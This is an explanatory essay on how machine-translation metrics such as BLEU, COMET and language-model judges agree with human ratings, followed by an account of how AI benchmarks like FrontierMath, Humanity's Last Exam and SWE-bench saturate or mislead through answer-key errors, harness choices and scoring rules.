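Callison-Burch and colleagues suspected in 2006 that BLEU was leading researchers to abandon good ideas. The evidence from the phrase-based years was mixed, but a follow-up at Google gives the suspicion much better support. In *Human-Paraphrased References Improve Neural Machine Translation*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2020) rebuilt the winning English-to-German system of 2019 step by step, scoring each step against both ordinary and paraphrased references. On text originally written in English, back-translation lowered ordinary BLEU from 42.3 to 39.4 but raised the paraphrased score from 12.6 to 13.1. Combining four networks raised ordinary BLEU from 41.1 to 43.6 but lowered the paraphrased score from 13.6 to 13.3. The researchers suspect that a combination favours wording that all the networks agree on, which tends to be the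 most ordinary.

They then tuned one version of the system to each score and had linguists compare the two on 1,000 sentences.

| | Tuned to ordinary BLEU | Tuned to paraphrased BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BLEU | 45.0 | 39.8 |
| Paraphrased BLEU | 13.4 | 13.7 |
| Quality (0 to 6) | 4.27 | 4.72 |
| Preferred for fluency | 27.2% | 63.8% |

A developer who went by the first row would have rejected the better system. Its quality gain of 0.45 is about three-quarters of the gain that Google's English-to-French raters found on the same scale when phrase-based translation was replaced by neural translation, although the languages and raters were different. The version tuned to ordinary BLEU translated "Tomorrow's a different beast" into a German sentence about an actual beast, while the other wrote that everything will be different tomorrow. The freer style sometimes caused errors too, such as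 translating "run" with a word for a stampede where the literal choice was correct.

### Blaming the metric or the references

The 2020 experiments separate the effect of changing the metric from the effect of changing the references. YiSi-1, which compares words by meaning instead of spelling, was the best metric for English to German at WMT 2019. The table gives Kendall's tau for each combination of metric and references.

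| | 2019, ordinary | 2019, paraphrased | 2018, ordinary | 2018, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| YiSi-1 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.91 |

For 2019, replacing the references helped about as much as replacing the metric, and doing both gave nearly the sum of the two gains. For 2018, replacing the references helped more, and with paraphrased references BLEU did as well as YiSi-1. BLEU is still partly at fault, because a metric that recognised every good wording would not depend on the style of the reference. But much of the problem that people had attributed to BLEU's formula came from the references, and a better formula used with the same references still has part of that problem.

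Raters scored the paraphrases slightly lower for accuracy than the references they came from (81.8 against 85.3 for the official one), perhaps because free wording is harder to check against the source. Adding the paraphrases to the ordinary references did not help. With two of each, tau was 0.75. Most wording that matches a paraphrase also matches an ordinary reference, so the common phrases still dominate the count. Bawden, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *A Study in Improving BLEU Reference Coverage with Diverse Automatic Paraphrasing*, also found only slight gains from adding paraphrases for translation into English, even when people had written them to be as varied as possible. They took this as a sign of limits in BLEU itself.

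A later test on Czech suggests that freer references are not always better. In *Quality and Quantity of Machine Translation References for Automatic Metrics*, Zouhar and Bojar (2024) scored English-to-Czech systems from 2020 against four human translations. Translation scholars wrote the most expensive one, deliberately restructuring sentences to avoid translationese. BLEU agreed less well with human ratings of single sentences when it used this version than when it used a good commercial translation (0.103 against 0.109), though the difference is tiny and both figures are low, as is usual for single sentences. Zouhar and Bojar think that the machine output of 2020 was too literal to match free references, and that such references may work better for language models, whose translations are more natural. Unlike the 2020 studies, they also found that averaging over several references helped.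 The strong results for paraphrasing all come from English to German, so it is unclear how far they extend to other language pairs.

The pattern returned with language models. Briva-Iglesias, Cavalheiro Camargo and Dogru (2024), in *Large Language Models "Ad Referendum"*, compared them with Google Translate on legal texts in four language pairs. Google Translate generally scored higher on automatic metrics, while professional translators rated GPT-4 as comparable or slightly better. *(Perhaps) Beyond Human Translation* (2024) reports a drop from 47.8 to 25.0 BLEU for a team of language-model agents that translates novels, and attributes it to BLEU's reliance on word overlap and to references written in a single style. In a supporting test, GPT-4o rephrased its own translations. BLEU fell sharply, while a learned metric that uses no reference hardly changed. The test shows that rewording alone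 can lower BLEU sharply, but not that it caused the drop for the agents.

WMT supplied a paraphrased German reference for its 2020 comparison of metrics. By 2023, mistakes in references were becoming as much of a problem as style, and Freitag's *Results of WMT23 Metrics Shared Task* (2023) reported bad references for some language pairs. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) examined WMT contests in which annotators had marked errors in both the human reference and the machine translations. The reference ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of three in 2024. Depending on the pair, between 19% and 87% of the reference's segments contained at least one error. A system loses matches when it correctly translates something that the reference mistranslates, just as errors in the Switchboard references counted against speech recognisers.

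## Whether BLEU fails among the best translation systems

By 2019 most systems in the WMT contest were neural, so BLEU's bias between different kinds of system mattered less. The new worry was that automatic metrics might stop working once translations became good. In *Results of the WMT19 Metrics Shared Task*, Ma, Wei and colleagues (2019) compared metrics with human ratings of 233 systems in 18 language pairs. BLEU's correlation with the ratings ranged from 0.74 to 0.99. They then recalculated the metrics' correlations, dropping the worst system each time until only the best four remained. In seven of the language pairs, the correlation fell towards zero or became negative. If metrics do fail on good translations, a flat BLEU curve for the leading systems is very weak evidence that they have stopped improving.

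### Small groups and outliers

In *Tangled up in BLEU*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020) doubted that translation quality caused BLEU's correlation with human ratings to weaken among the best systems. If it did, the correlation should drop most sharply in the four language pairs where the leading systems of 2019 came close to human translators. As the comparison narrowed to the best systems, the correlation fell for German to English and English to German, stayed about the same for English to Russian, and rose for English to Chinese. It also fell for English to Kazakh, where even the best systems were far worse than human translators.

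They then fixed the size of the group and moved it step by step from the worst systems to the best. With four systems at a time, the correlations varied widely without any consistent trend. For German to English, BLEU's correlation with the raters was almost perfectly positive for the systems ranked second to fifth and almost perfectly negative for those ranked first to fourth. Because the two groups share three systems, the correlation can change that much only if those three are nearly tied and the remaining system in each group determines the result.

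A simple model shows why close groups give low correlations. If s is the standard deviation of the systems' true quality and e is the standard deviation of the metric's random errors, the expected correlation is

r = s / √(s² + e²)

Suppose a metric's errors have a standard deviation of 2 points. Across a contest in which the systems' quality has a standard deviation of 6 points, the correlation between the metric's scores and quality is 0.95. Among four leaders whose quality has a standard deviation of 1 point, it is 0.45, even though the metric is just as accurate. Errors in the human ratings lower the correlation further, and Ma and colleagues had themselves noted that people struggle to rank systems of nearly equal quality.

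The same sensitivity can make a metric look better than it is. If four systems have human ratings of 70, 71, 72 and 73 and BLEU scores of 31, 29, 30 and 28, the correlation is −0.8. Adding one much worse system, with a rating of 40 and a BLEU score of 10, raises it to 0.98.

To find such outliers, Mathur and colleagues measured each system's distance from the median rating, in units of a typical distance:

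z = (s − median(s)) / (1.483 × median(|s − median(s)|))

Here s is a system's human rating, and they removed any system whose z was above 2.5 or below −2.5. In the example, the terrible system has a z of about −21. The more usual calculation, which uses the mean and standard deviation, would put it less than two standard deviations from the mean, because its own rating lowers the mean and inflates the standard deviation.

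The table shows the effect on BLEU and on YiSi-1, the metric that compares words by meaning.

| Direction (systems, outliers) | BLEU, all systems | BLEU, without outliers | YiSi-1, all systems | YiSi-1, without outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German (22, 2) | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| English to Kazakh (11, 2) | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Chinese to English (15, 2) | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
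| Lithuanian to English (11, 1) | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Gujarati to English (11, 1) | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 1.00 |

For English to German, BLEU correlates with human judgments nearly as well as YiSi-1 does until the two outlier systems are removed. The most extreme case is YiSi-2, which scores translations without a reference. Its correlation for the same language pair drops from 0.92 to −0.01, so it had only separated the bad systems from the rest. For translation from Gujarati, removing the outlier raises BLEU's correlation, because BLEU had scored that system too high. Across the twelve language pairs with outliers, removing them lowers BLEU's average correlation modestly, from 0.90 to 0.84. The size of the effect is uncertain, because a different program for calculating BLEU gave correlations of 0.92 with the outliers and 0.42 without them for English to German.

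These results remove most of the evidence that metrics fail among the best systems, but they don't prove that BLEU works for those systems. A typical language pair has only 10 to 15 systems, which is too few to tell. For English to German, BLEU ranked the leading 2019 entries much better with paraphrased references, so at least some of the poor agreement was real.

### Choosing between two systems

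Researchers usually want to know whether a new system is better than an old one and rarely need a correlation, so Mathur and colleagues also compared the 2019 systems in 1,362 pairs. For each pair, they tested whether the difference in BLEU was statistically significant, meaning too large to attribute to chance, and did the same for the human ratings.

When BLEU showed no significant difference between two systems, people still rated one significantly better about half the time. When BLEU showed a significant difference of less than 3 points, human ratings did not differ significantly for more than half of the pairs. Even when the difference was 3 to 5 points, raters judged about a quarter of the pairs to be of similar quality. Most papers at the time reported gains of one or two points, which people could detect only about half the time.

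Some of those undetected gains may have been real but too small to detect with the number of ratings collected. Too few ratings can't explain the opposite error, where people saw a clear difference that BLEU scores did not show. BLEU can therefore easily stay flat for a year or two while translation improves, and a one-point rise may not reflect any improvement. More than half of each metric's wrong decisions were shared by all five metrics tested, including BLEU.

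A much larger comparison came from Microsoft. For Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues (2021), in *To Ship or Not to Ship*, paid bilingual raters had given 2.3 million ratings to translations by 4,380 systems between 2018 and 2021. The raters saw the source sentence but no reference, so its wording could not influence them. The researchers counted how often each metric preferred the same system as the raters:

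accuracy = pairs in which metric and raters prefer the same system / all pairs

They tested BLEU against several newer metrics, including chrF, which counts shared runs of characters, and COMET, a learned metric. Such metrics are neural networks trained on past human ratings to predict how people would rate a new translation.

| Pairs of systems | Number | BLEU | chrF | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
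| All | 3,344 | 74.6% | 75.6% | 83.4% |
| Significantly different to raters | 1,717 | 88.2% | 89.5% | 96.5% |
| Different, but not by a wide margin | 541 | 74.3% | 75.0% | 90.6% |

Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The figures for all pairs look poor partly because, in nearly half of the pairs, raters could not reliably tell the two systems apart. The table implies that accuracy on those pairs was about 60% for BLEU and 70% for COMET.

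The last row is the most useful for judging the claim about leading systems, because it leaves out the near-ties and the easy cases. BLEU ranked one in four of these pairs incorrectly, and COMET fewer than one in ten. So BLEU has more trouble with similar systems than noise in the human ratings can explain, but this comparison doesn't link the trouble to high quality. Among all the pairs that people clearly separated, BLEU gave the worse system a higher score 203 times. The median BLEU difference in those cases was 1.3 points, about the size of a typical published gain.

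COMET was trained on WMT's ratings, mostly of news, which might have given it an unfair advantage on similar text. But it was also right in 97.3% of pairs for languages that WMT's raters had never covered, compared with 89.9% for BLEU. On 78 pairs tested with parliamentary discussions, COMET was right in 93.6% and BLEU in 61.5%. Over all pairs, a version of COMET that used no reference was right in 83.2%, nearly as many as the ordinary version, which is encouraging because the wording of references had caused so much trouble.

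### Whether reliance on BLEU held back better models

Microsoft used BLEU to decide which new models to give human evaluations, and Kocmi and colleagues looked for signs that this had led the company to reject good models. They compared two kinds of system pairs in which raters saw a significant difference. "Incremental" pairs matched Microsoft's latest model with its best model of the previous year. "Independent" pairs matched the latest model with another company's system, which Microsoft had not selected by BLEU.

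| Metric | Incremental pairs (161) | Independent pairs (246) |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 99.4% | 90.7% |
| chrF | 98.1% | 91.5% |
| COMET | 98.1% | 98.4% |

On independent pairs, BLEU made about 23 mistakes and COMET about four. On incremental pairs, BLEU made one mistake and had the highest accuracy of any metric. According to the researchers, this is because models with lower BLEU scores never reached the raters, so the data omit cases in which the better model had a lower BLEU score.

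BLEU beats COMET on incremental pairs by only two pairs, which could easily be chance. The jump in BLEU's own accuracy is better evidence, but it could also mean that a year's work on a model usually produced an improvement that every metric could detect. Kocmi and colleagues state in their abstract that BLEU impeded the development of better models, but they call the evidence indirect when they discuss these figures. Confirming the claim would require human ratings of the rejected models, which they did not have. Google's experiment with one system tuned to two versions of BLEU is stronger evidence that following the usual version can lead a developer to choose the worse system.

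If BLEU misled Microsoft, it could have misled almost everyone in machine translation. Marie and colleagues (2021), whose survey Kocmi and colleagues cite, found that 98.8% of machine translation papers used BLEU. Many papers did not test whether their gains were statistically significant, and almost 40% of those from 2020 copied scores from earlier papers instead of recalculating them. Copied scores may not be comparable because BLEU, like word error rate, varies with how a program prepares the text. Better metrics were also available. In every year of WMT's metric tests that Kocmi and colleagues reviewed, chrF's average correlation with human ratings was at least as high as BLEU's.

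Testing BLEU differences for statistical significance would have helped somewhat. When Kocmi and colleagues ignored differences that could be due to chance, BLEU's accuracy on the remaining pairs of systems rose from 74.6% to 83.4%. But raters had seen a clear difference in 27% of the pairs they set aside, so strictly rejecting small BLEU gains would also have discarded many real improvements.

### When the human ratings are wrong

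All these comparisons assume that human ratings are correct. In March 2018 Microsoft announced that its system translated Chinese news into English as well as professional translators. Microsoft based this claim on ratings of single sentences. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) then asked professional translators to compare the system's output with human translations. The translators had no significant preference as to which kept the meaning better when they judged single sentences, but they preferred the human translations when they judged whole articles, where inconsistent terms show up.

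Rankings also depend on who rates the translations. Freitag and colleagues (2021) had professional translators mark every error in English-to-German and Chinese-to-English translations from the 2020 WMT contest. The contest's own ratings had placed some machine translations above human ones, but the professionals clearly preferred the human translations and ranked the systems substantially differently. The researchers concluded that crowd workers favoured literal translations and were less reliable than some automatic metrics.

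This casts some doubt on the 2019 figures. For most translation into English, the raters were crowd workers who saw the reference but not the source. If they preferred literal wording, they shared one of BLEU's biases, which would have made BLEU's correlations with their ratings too high. Microsoft's bilingual raters were better placed to judge translations, but they too scored random sentences, so they would have missed most problems that appear only across a whole text.

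Later evidence shows how much individual raters differ. For *Hy-MT3* (2026), the Chinese company Tencent had ten annotators with degrees or training in English score 651 translations between Chinese and English from 0 to 100. The standard deviation of the ten scores for a translation averaged 15.6 points. When the annotators' scores were used to choose the better of two translations, the choices matched an expert standard only 54.7% of the time on average, compared with 59.9% for Tencent's automatic judge, which is based on language models.

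Consistent scores don't show that the judge is accurate, since a judge that repeats the same mistake every time is perfectly consistent. Tencent presents it as an advantage that the judge's scores varied by only 3.3 points over ten runs, but ten runs of one judge are bound to agree more than ten different people. Averaging also reduces the random variation in human ratings, but it can't remove a judge's bias. If raters' deviations are independent, rating two systems once on each of 500 sentences gives a standard error of about one point for the difference between them, even when single ratings vary by 15.6.

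### Learned metrics and language models from 2024 to 2026

General-purpose language models now lead WMT. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was among the winners in nine language pairs. Human translations were in the top group in seven of eleven language pairs. In 2025 Gemini 2.5 had the most wins. *WMT 2025 Machine Translation Benchmark* (Dranch, 2025) reports that dedicated translation engines such as Google Translate and DeepL scored below language models on every task.

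The 2024 contest also exposed a weakness of learned metrics. Unbabel's Tower-70B came first on automatic scores but not with human judges. Many developers now have a system produce many candidate translations and use a learned metric to pick one. The chosen translation tends to be good, but its score also tends to be too high. Suppose that a hundred candidates are equally good and the metric's random errors have a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest score will then be about 5 points above the average, though that translation is no better than the others. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) therefore warned that its automatic ranking might favour systems that use such methods. Google's attempt to train for a BLEU-like reward in 2016 had failed in a similar way.

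Learned metrics have other faults that BLEU doesn't have. Like SemDist for speech, COMET gives a score that nobody can trace to particular words. Kocmi and colleagues warned in 2021 that such metrics might give more weight to fluency than to accuracy, or give unfairly high scores to a translation system built on the same language model as the metric. They still recommended COMET, with chrF as a second check.

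By 2026 the order had partly reversed. *Hy-MT3* reproduces results from that year's WMT metric test, averaged over eight translation directions. The figures for whole systems are a form of pairwise accuracy that gives partial credit when the ratings don't clearly establish which system is better. The figures for single passages are correlations between differences in the metric's scores and differences in the raters' scores.

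| Metric | Whole systems | Single passages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash as judge, without a reference | 0.924 | 0.736 |
| chrF | 0.890 | 0.601 |
| spBLEU (BLEU on pieces of words) | 0.885 | 0.566 |
| COMET, 2022 version | 0.862 | 0.610 |
| xCOMET, a later and larger version | 0.822 | 0.540 |

A variant of BLEU now ranked systems better than the learned metrics that had clearly beaten it in 2021. Developers habitually select output with learned metrics, which may have made those metrics less informative, and the older COMET was trained on translations made before language models became dominant. The references may also have favoured BLEU. According to the WMT (2026) task description, these were machine translations that people had corrected or that a program had selected. As in the online-course study, such references favour wording close to the original machine output. If that output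 came from a strong system, overlap metrics will favour strong systems partly by accident. The published results don't separate these explanations, so BLEU's recovery may not last.

Language models are the best automatic judges of translation, but their record is uneven. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie et al., 2025) found them strong at ranking systems but weaker than older reference-based metrics at judging single passages. A year later, the best language models led at both. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) found that on some tasks they agreed with people as well as people agreed with each other, but agreement varied a lot with the language pair, the subject and the rating method.

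Developers already use these judges to choose their systems' output. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) had language models write and refine several candidates for each passage, then had other language models compare the candidates in pairs and vote for a winner. On the 2025 test, this worked clearly better than picking the candidate with the highest individual score. However, a similar language model used later to score the contest would overrate the chosen output, just as COMET overrates output chosen by COMET.

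Some evidence suggests that automatic scores no longer separate the leading models. Tencent scored translations by many systems with its own judge and with GEMBA, an older method that also uses a language model to score translations. The four models below had the highest average scores from Tencent's judge across four sets of tests, and all were allowed to reason before answering.

| Model | Tencent's judge | GEMBA |
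|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94.09 | 82.68 |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 92.13 | 82.77 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 92.08 | 82.96 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.84 | 83.25 |

The two methods rank the four models in exactly opposite order, although both give much smaller models far lower scores. With only four models, the reversal could be chance, and Mathur and colleagues' warning about small groups applies here too. DeepSeek's first place is also suspect because Tencent's judge averages the scores of two language models, one of which is DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash itself.

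Easy test material is part of the problem. On Tencent's test of English paired with 31 widely used languages other than Chinese, seven leading models score between 94.6 and 96.8 on its judge. On the WMT 2026 material, they score between 78 and 93. The organisers had already called for harder tests in the subtitle of Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues' *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (2025), "Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets". In the 2025 contest, people judged only about half of the systems. For the next year, WMT planned to have people judge every system except obviously bad ones, and to stop using automatic scores to drop the weaker entries (WMT 2026).

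People could still tell the best systems apart in at least some languages. NetEase's *WPS翻译14个方向登榜WMT26评测报告* (2026) reports that people evaluated 46 systems, and that an entry from the Chinese software company Kingsoft was in the top group in 14 of 23 translation directions. From English into traditional Chinese, Kingsoft's entry scored 80.5, 6.2 points ahead of the next system.

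## Flat and saturated AI benchmark curves in 2025 and 2026

Tests in fields other than translation have also become too easy for the best models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) reports that most AI benchmarks saturate within years or even months of their release. After that, their curves are flat whether or not the models keep improving.

### FrontierMath and the ceiling

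FrontierMath is a set of mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. When its hardest part, Tier 4, appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro later solved six of the 48 problems, or 13%. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 97.6%.

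In June 2026, according to systems-analysis.ru, Epoch AI released a second version of the test with 43 Tier 4 problems, two of them public. A score of 97.6% means solving 40 of the 41 private problems. Some of the rise above 38% may come from the revision. Nobody has published an old model's scores on both versions, the kind of check that Graham and colleagues made for translation. But the rise from 5% to 38% happened on the first version, and OpenAI's models rose from 83.0% to 97.6% on the second version alone.

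OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and could see 28 of the original 48 problems with their solutions, which might have given its models an unfair advantage. But GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 problems and 55% of the 20 that Epoch AI withheld. The difference could be chance with so few problems, but cheating or tuning would produce a difference in the opposite direction.

A later model can solve at most one more Tier 4 problem than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's figures for two successive models show that other tests were already nearly saturated.

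| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 94.6% | 96.0% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 92.5% | 95.0% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, second version | 83.0% | 97.6% |
| Terminal-Bench Science (research tasks on a computer) | 22.4% | 64.6% |
| ExploitBench, flaws from June to August 2026 | 5.5% | 39.0% |

The score on Terminal-Bench Science nearly tripled, but anyone who followed only GPQA Diamond would have seen a gain of 1.4 points and might have called it a plateau.

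Scores also depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*), while OpenAI reports 99.9% with its own. OpenAI says it changed two settings to match real use, not to target this test. Even if so, a curve that switches harness between two models can show a jump of up to 37 points that has nothing to do with the models.

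### Joining many tests on one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index is an attempt to get past the ceiling of any single test. Ho and colleagues describe the method. Every model has a capability C, and every test has a difficulty D and a slope α, which depends on how widely its questions vary in difficulty. The predicted score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. Suppose two tests each have a slope of 2, with difficulties of 1 and 3. A model with a capability of 2 scores 88% on the easy test and 12% on the hard one, and a model with a capability of 3 scores 98% and 50%. The same one-unit gain in capability raises the score by 10 points on the easy test and 38 points on the hard one.

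C, D and α are all unknown, so a program looks for the values that best fit the published scores. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. They dropped every model with scores on three tests or fewer, because without models scored on several tests, a low score on a new test could mean either a hard test or a weak model.

The capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. *Frontier Lag* (2026) explains that the public index uses a different scale, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On that scale, the rise is around 13 to 16 points a year, depending on which release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet is used as the anchor.

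The joined curve became steeper while many single tests were flattening out. Ho and colleagues found a break in April 2024, with the curve rising 0.35 units a year before it and 0.69 units a year after. However, their method also reported an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none. Epoch AI's later *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used different methods and found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, improved two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth measure came from WeirdML V2, where a model gets five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. It showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change of pace would have been hard to detect.

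A trend line for the best model can also hide which developers are improving. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, points out that the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models kept to their earlier trend until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled.

The method's strongest assumption is that one number can describe a model. Ho and colleagues know that this is false and show where it fails. Claude models do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and worse on GeoBench, a test that involves images. The index also inherits the mistakes of the tests it combines, and mathematics and reasoning are probably overrepresented among them. Splitting one test into two would double its weight. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) also notes that the index is not tied to any outside quantity, such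 as how long a task takes a person, so nobody can say what a ten-point difference means.

Whether a combined score shows progress can depend heavily on which tests it includes. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another combined score, GPT-5.6 Sol scores 60.9 and GPT-6 Astra 61.2, so the index shows almost no progress between the two models in the table above. A combined score is harder to saturate than a single test, but it can still go flat if the newest models have little left to gain on its tests, or if developers haven't tried to improve on them.

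### Wrong answers in the answer key

Errors in reference transcripts put a floor under measured word error rates. Errors in a test's answer key similarly limit the highest score a model can get by answering correctly, because it loses a point wherever the key is wrong.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, of a kind that would typically take a world expert up to a day. GPT-6 Astra solved 49, but its score was lower at first because several of its answers differed from the experts' solutions. The experts then rechecked their solutions and found subtle errors, and in all those cases Astra's answer matched the corrected solution. Chandra and colleagues don't say how many such cases there were. If there were three, Astra's uncorrected score would have been 46, the same as Claude Opus 5.5's.

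The correction is convincing because the answers are numbers that are hard to guess. It is probably incomplete, though, because a wrong solution would not have been flagged if Astra gave the same answer. Each model was also run on the test only once, so a difference of one or two problems means little.

The best-known case is Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 difficult questions from many fields. Its review rules, published in *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), call for questions with a single, objectively correct answer. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse checked the chemistry and biology questions that had no images and found that published research contradicted about 29% of the official answers. The exam's team later estimated expert disagreement at about 18% for a similar group of questions. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a systematic revision of the exam, notes that people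 usually report the results as a single accuracy figure, which assumes that errors are few and evenly spread.

Hard tests are especially prone to this because their makers often keep only the questions that current models get wrong. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have a wrong official answer. If current models correctly answer 60% of the other 950, the organisers discard 570 and keep 380. They also keep nearly all of the 50 bad questions, because a model can usually match a wrong official answer only by making the same mistake. The share of bad questions therefore rises from 5% to about 12%.

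With 18% of the answer key wrong, a perfect model would score about 82%. According to OpenAI's comparison, Claude Opus 5, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 scored 63.6%, 63.8% and 65.0% on the exam with tools. Those scores look like a plateau, but on FrontierMath Tier 4 Opus 5 scored 73.2% and both Fable models scored 87.8%. Bad questions may explain some of the flatness on the exam, but they can't easily explain all of it, since the scores are still well below 82% and the exam covers many subjects that have little to do with mathematics.

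### Good scores and unreliable work

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 prompts that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four close variants. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on single attempts, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across a family.

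Simple arithmetic accounts for most of the drop. A model that is right 97% of the time, with its mistakes falling at random, has an 89% chance (0.97⁴) of getting four answers in a row right. At 96% accuracy, the chance is 85%. So the stricter score is mainly the error rate of 2% to 4% expressed in a form that matters to someone who relies on the model repeatedly. It also shows that the mistakes are scattered over many families, because a model that failed the same few families every time would have a consistent score as high as its ordinary one. The more informative finding is that 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, where extra reasoning helped far less than it did on text.

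Kelly and colleagues chose prompts on which a frontier model's failure would be surprising, so these error rates don't apply to easy questions in general.

In programming, the weakness is in what the tests check. In SWE-bench Verified, a model tries to fix real problems in open-source software, and a fix counts as correct if it passes the project's automatic tests. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has twice compared such tests with human review. In 2025 it gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 programming tasks. The model's work passed the automatic tests on 38% of the tasks, but none of the passing work that METR reviewed was ready to use, because of missing tests, poor documentation or untidy code.

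The second comparison, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (Whitfill, Wu and colleagues, 2026), was larger. Four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 296 fixes by models from mid-2024 to late 2025. They would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the tests. They also rejected about a third of the human fixes that the projects had accepted. After an adjustment for this, the models' acceptance rate was still about 24 percentage points below their test scores. The acceptance rate also rose more slowly than the test scores, by a difference of nearly 10 points a year, though METR is less confident in that result. If it holds, the automatic score overstated the pace of progress as well as the level, but acceptance was still rising.

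### Curves that the scoring rule bends

Many tasks count as solved only if every step is right. If a task has ten steps and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, it solves the task with probability p^10.

| Success on each step | All ten steps right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Raising success on each step from 50% to 80% lifts the all-correct score by only 11 points, while raising it from 80% to 90% lifts the score from 11% to 35%. A steadily improving model therefore appears to stagnate for a long time and then improve suddenly. Real models depart from the formula because they can correct earlier mistakes and because some steps are much harder than others.

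In 2023, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* argued that "emergent abilities", skills that seem absent in small language models and appear abruptly in large ones, can be a product of the scoring rule. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo took arithmetic problems on which GPT-3 models of increasing size had shown such a jump. The usual score gave credit only if every digit was right. When they counted how many digits would have to change to correct each answer, the same outputs improved smoothly with model size. They also found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in a large collection of tests appeared under two scoring rules, one for exact matches and one for multiple choice.

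Jason Wei, who had led the earlier work on emergence, replied that an almost correct sum is still wrong and that exact match is often what people care about. That is a fair point about usefulness, but it doesn't refute Schaeffer's explanation of the sudden jump. Du and colleagues raised a stronger objection in 2024. They found tasks on which models did no better than guessing until their pretraining loss fell below a certain value, even under scoring rules that give partial credit. So some flat stretches come from the scoring rule, but on some tasks models do seem to learn nothing measurable for a while. Rescoring the old outputs with partial credit is an easy way to find out which explanation applies.

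### The pretraining plateau of 2024

In November 2024 Reuters reported that Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company, thought that results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous amount of text. His claim was about the gains from making that stage bigger, but news coverage at the time easily turned it into one about AI as a whole. There was no public curve to check his claim against.

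Two years later, OpenAI released its record of pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that this loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next.

loss = −(ln p1 + ln p2 + … + ln pN) / N

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists log-perplexities of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. These values (lower is better) correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40%, and 47% for the right token.

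*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), a METR analysis, fits two straight lines to the losses of 13 models over time, all measured on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

The curve Sutskever was talking about was nearly flat for OpenAI's main models. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. But GPT-4.5, a much larger model from early 2025, did as well as GPT-5.5 did a year later, which suggests that more scale still lowered the loss when OpenAI paid for it.

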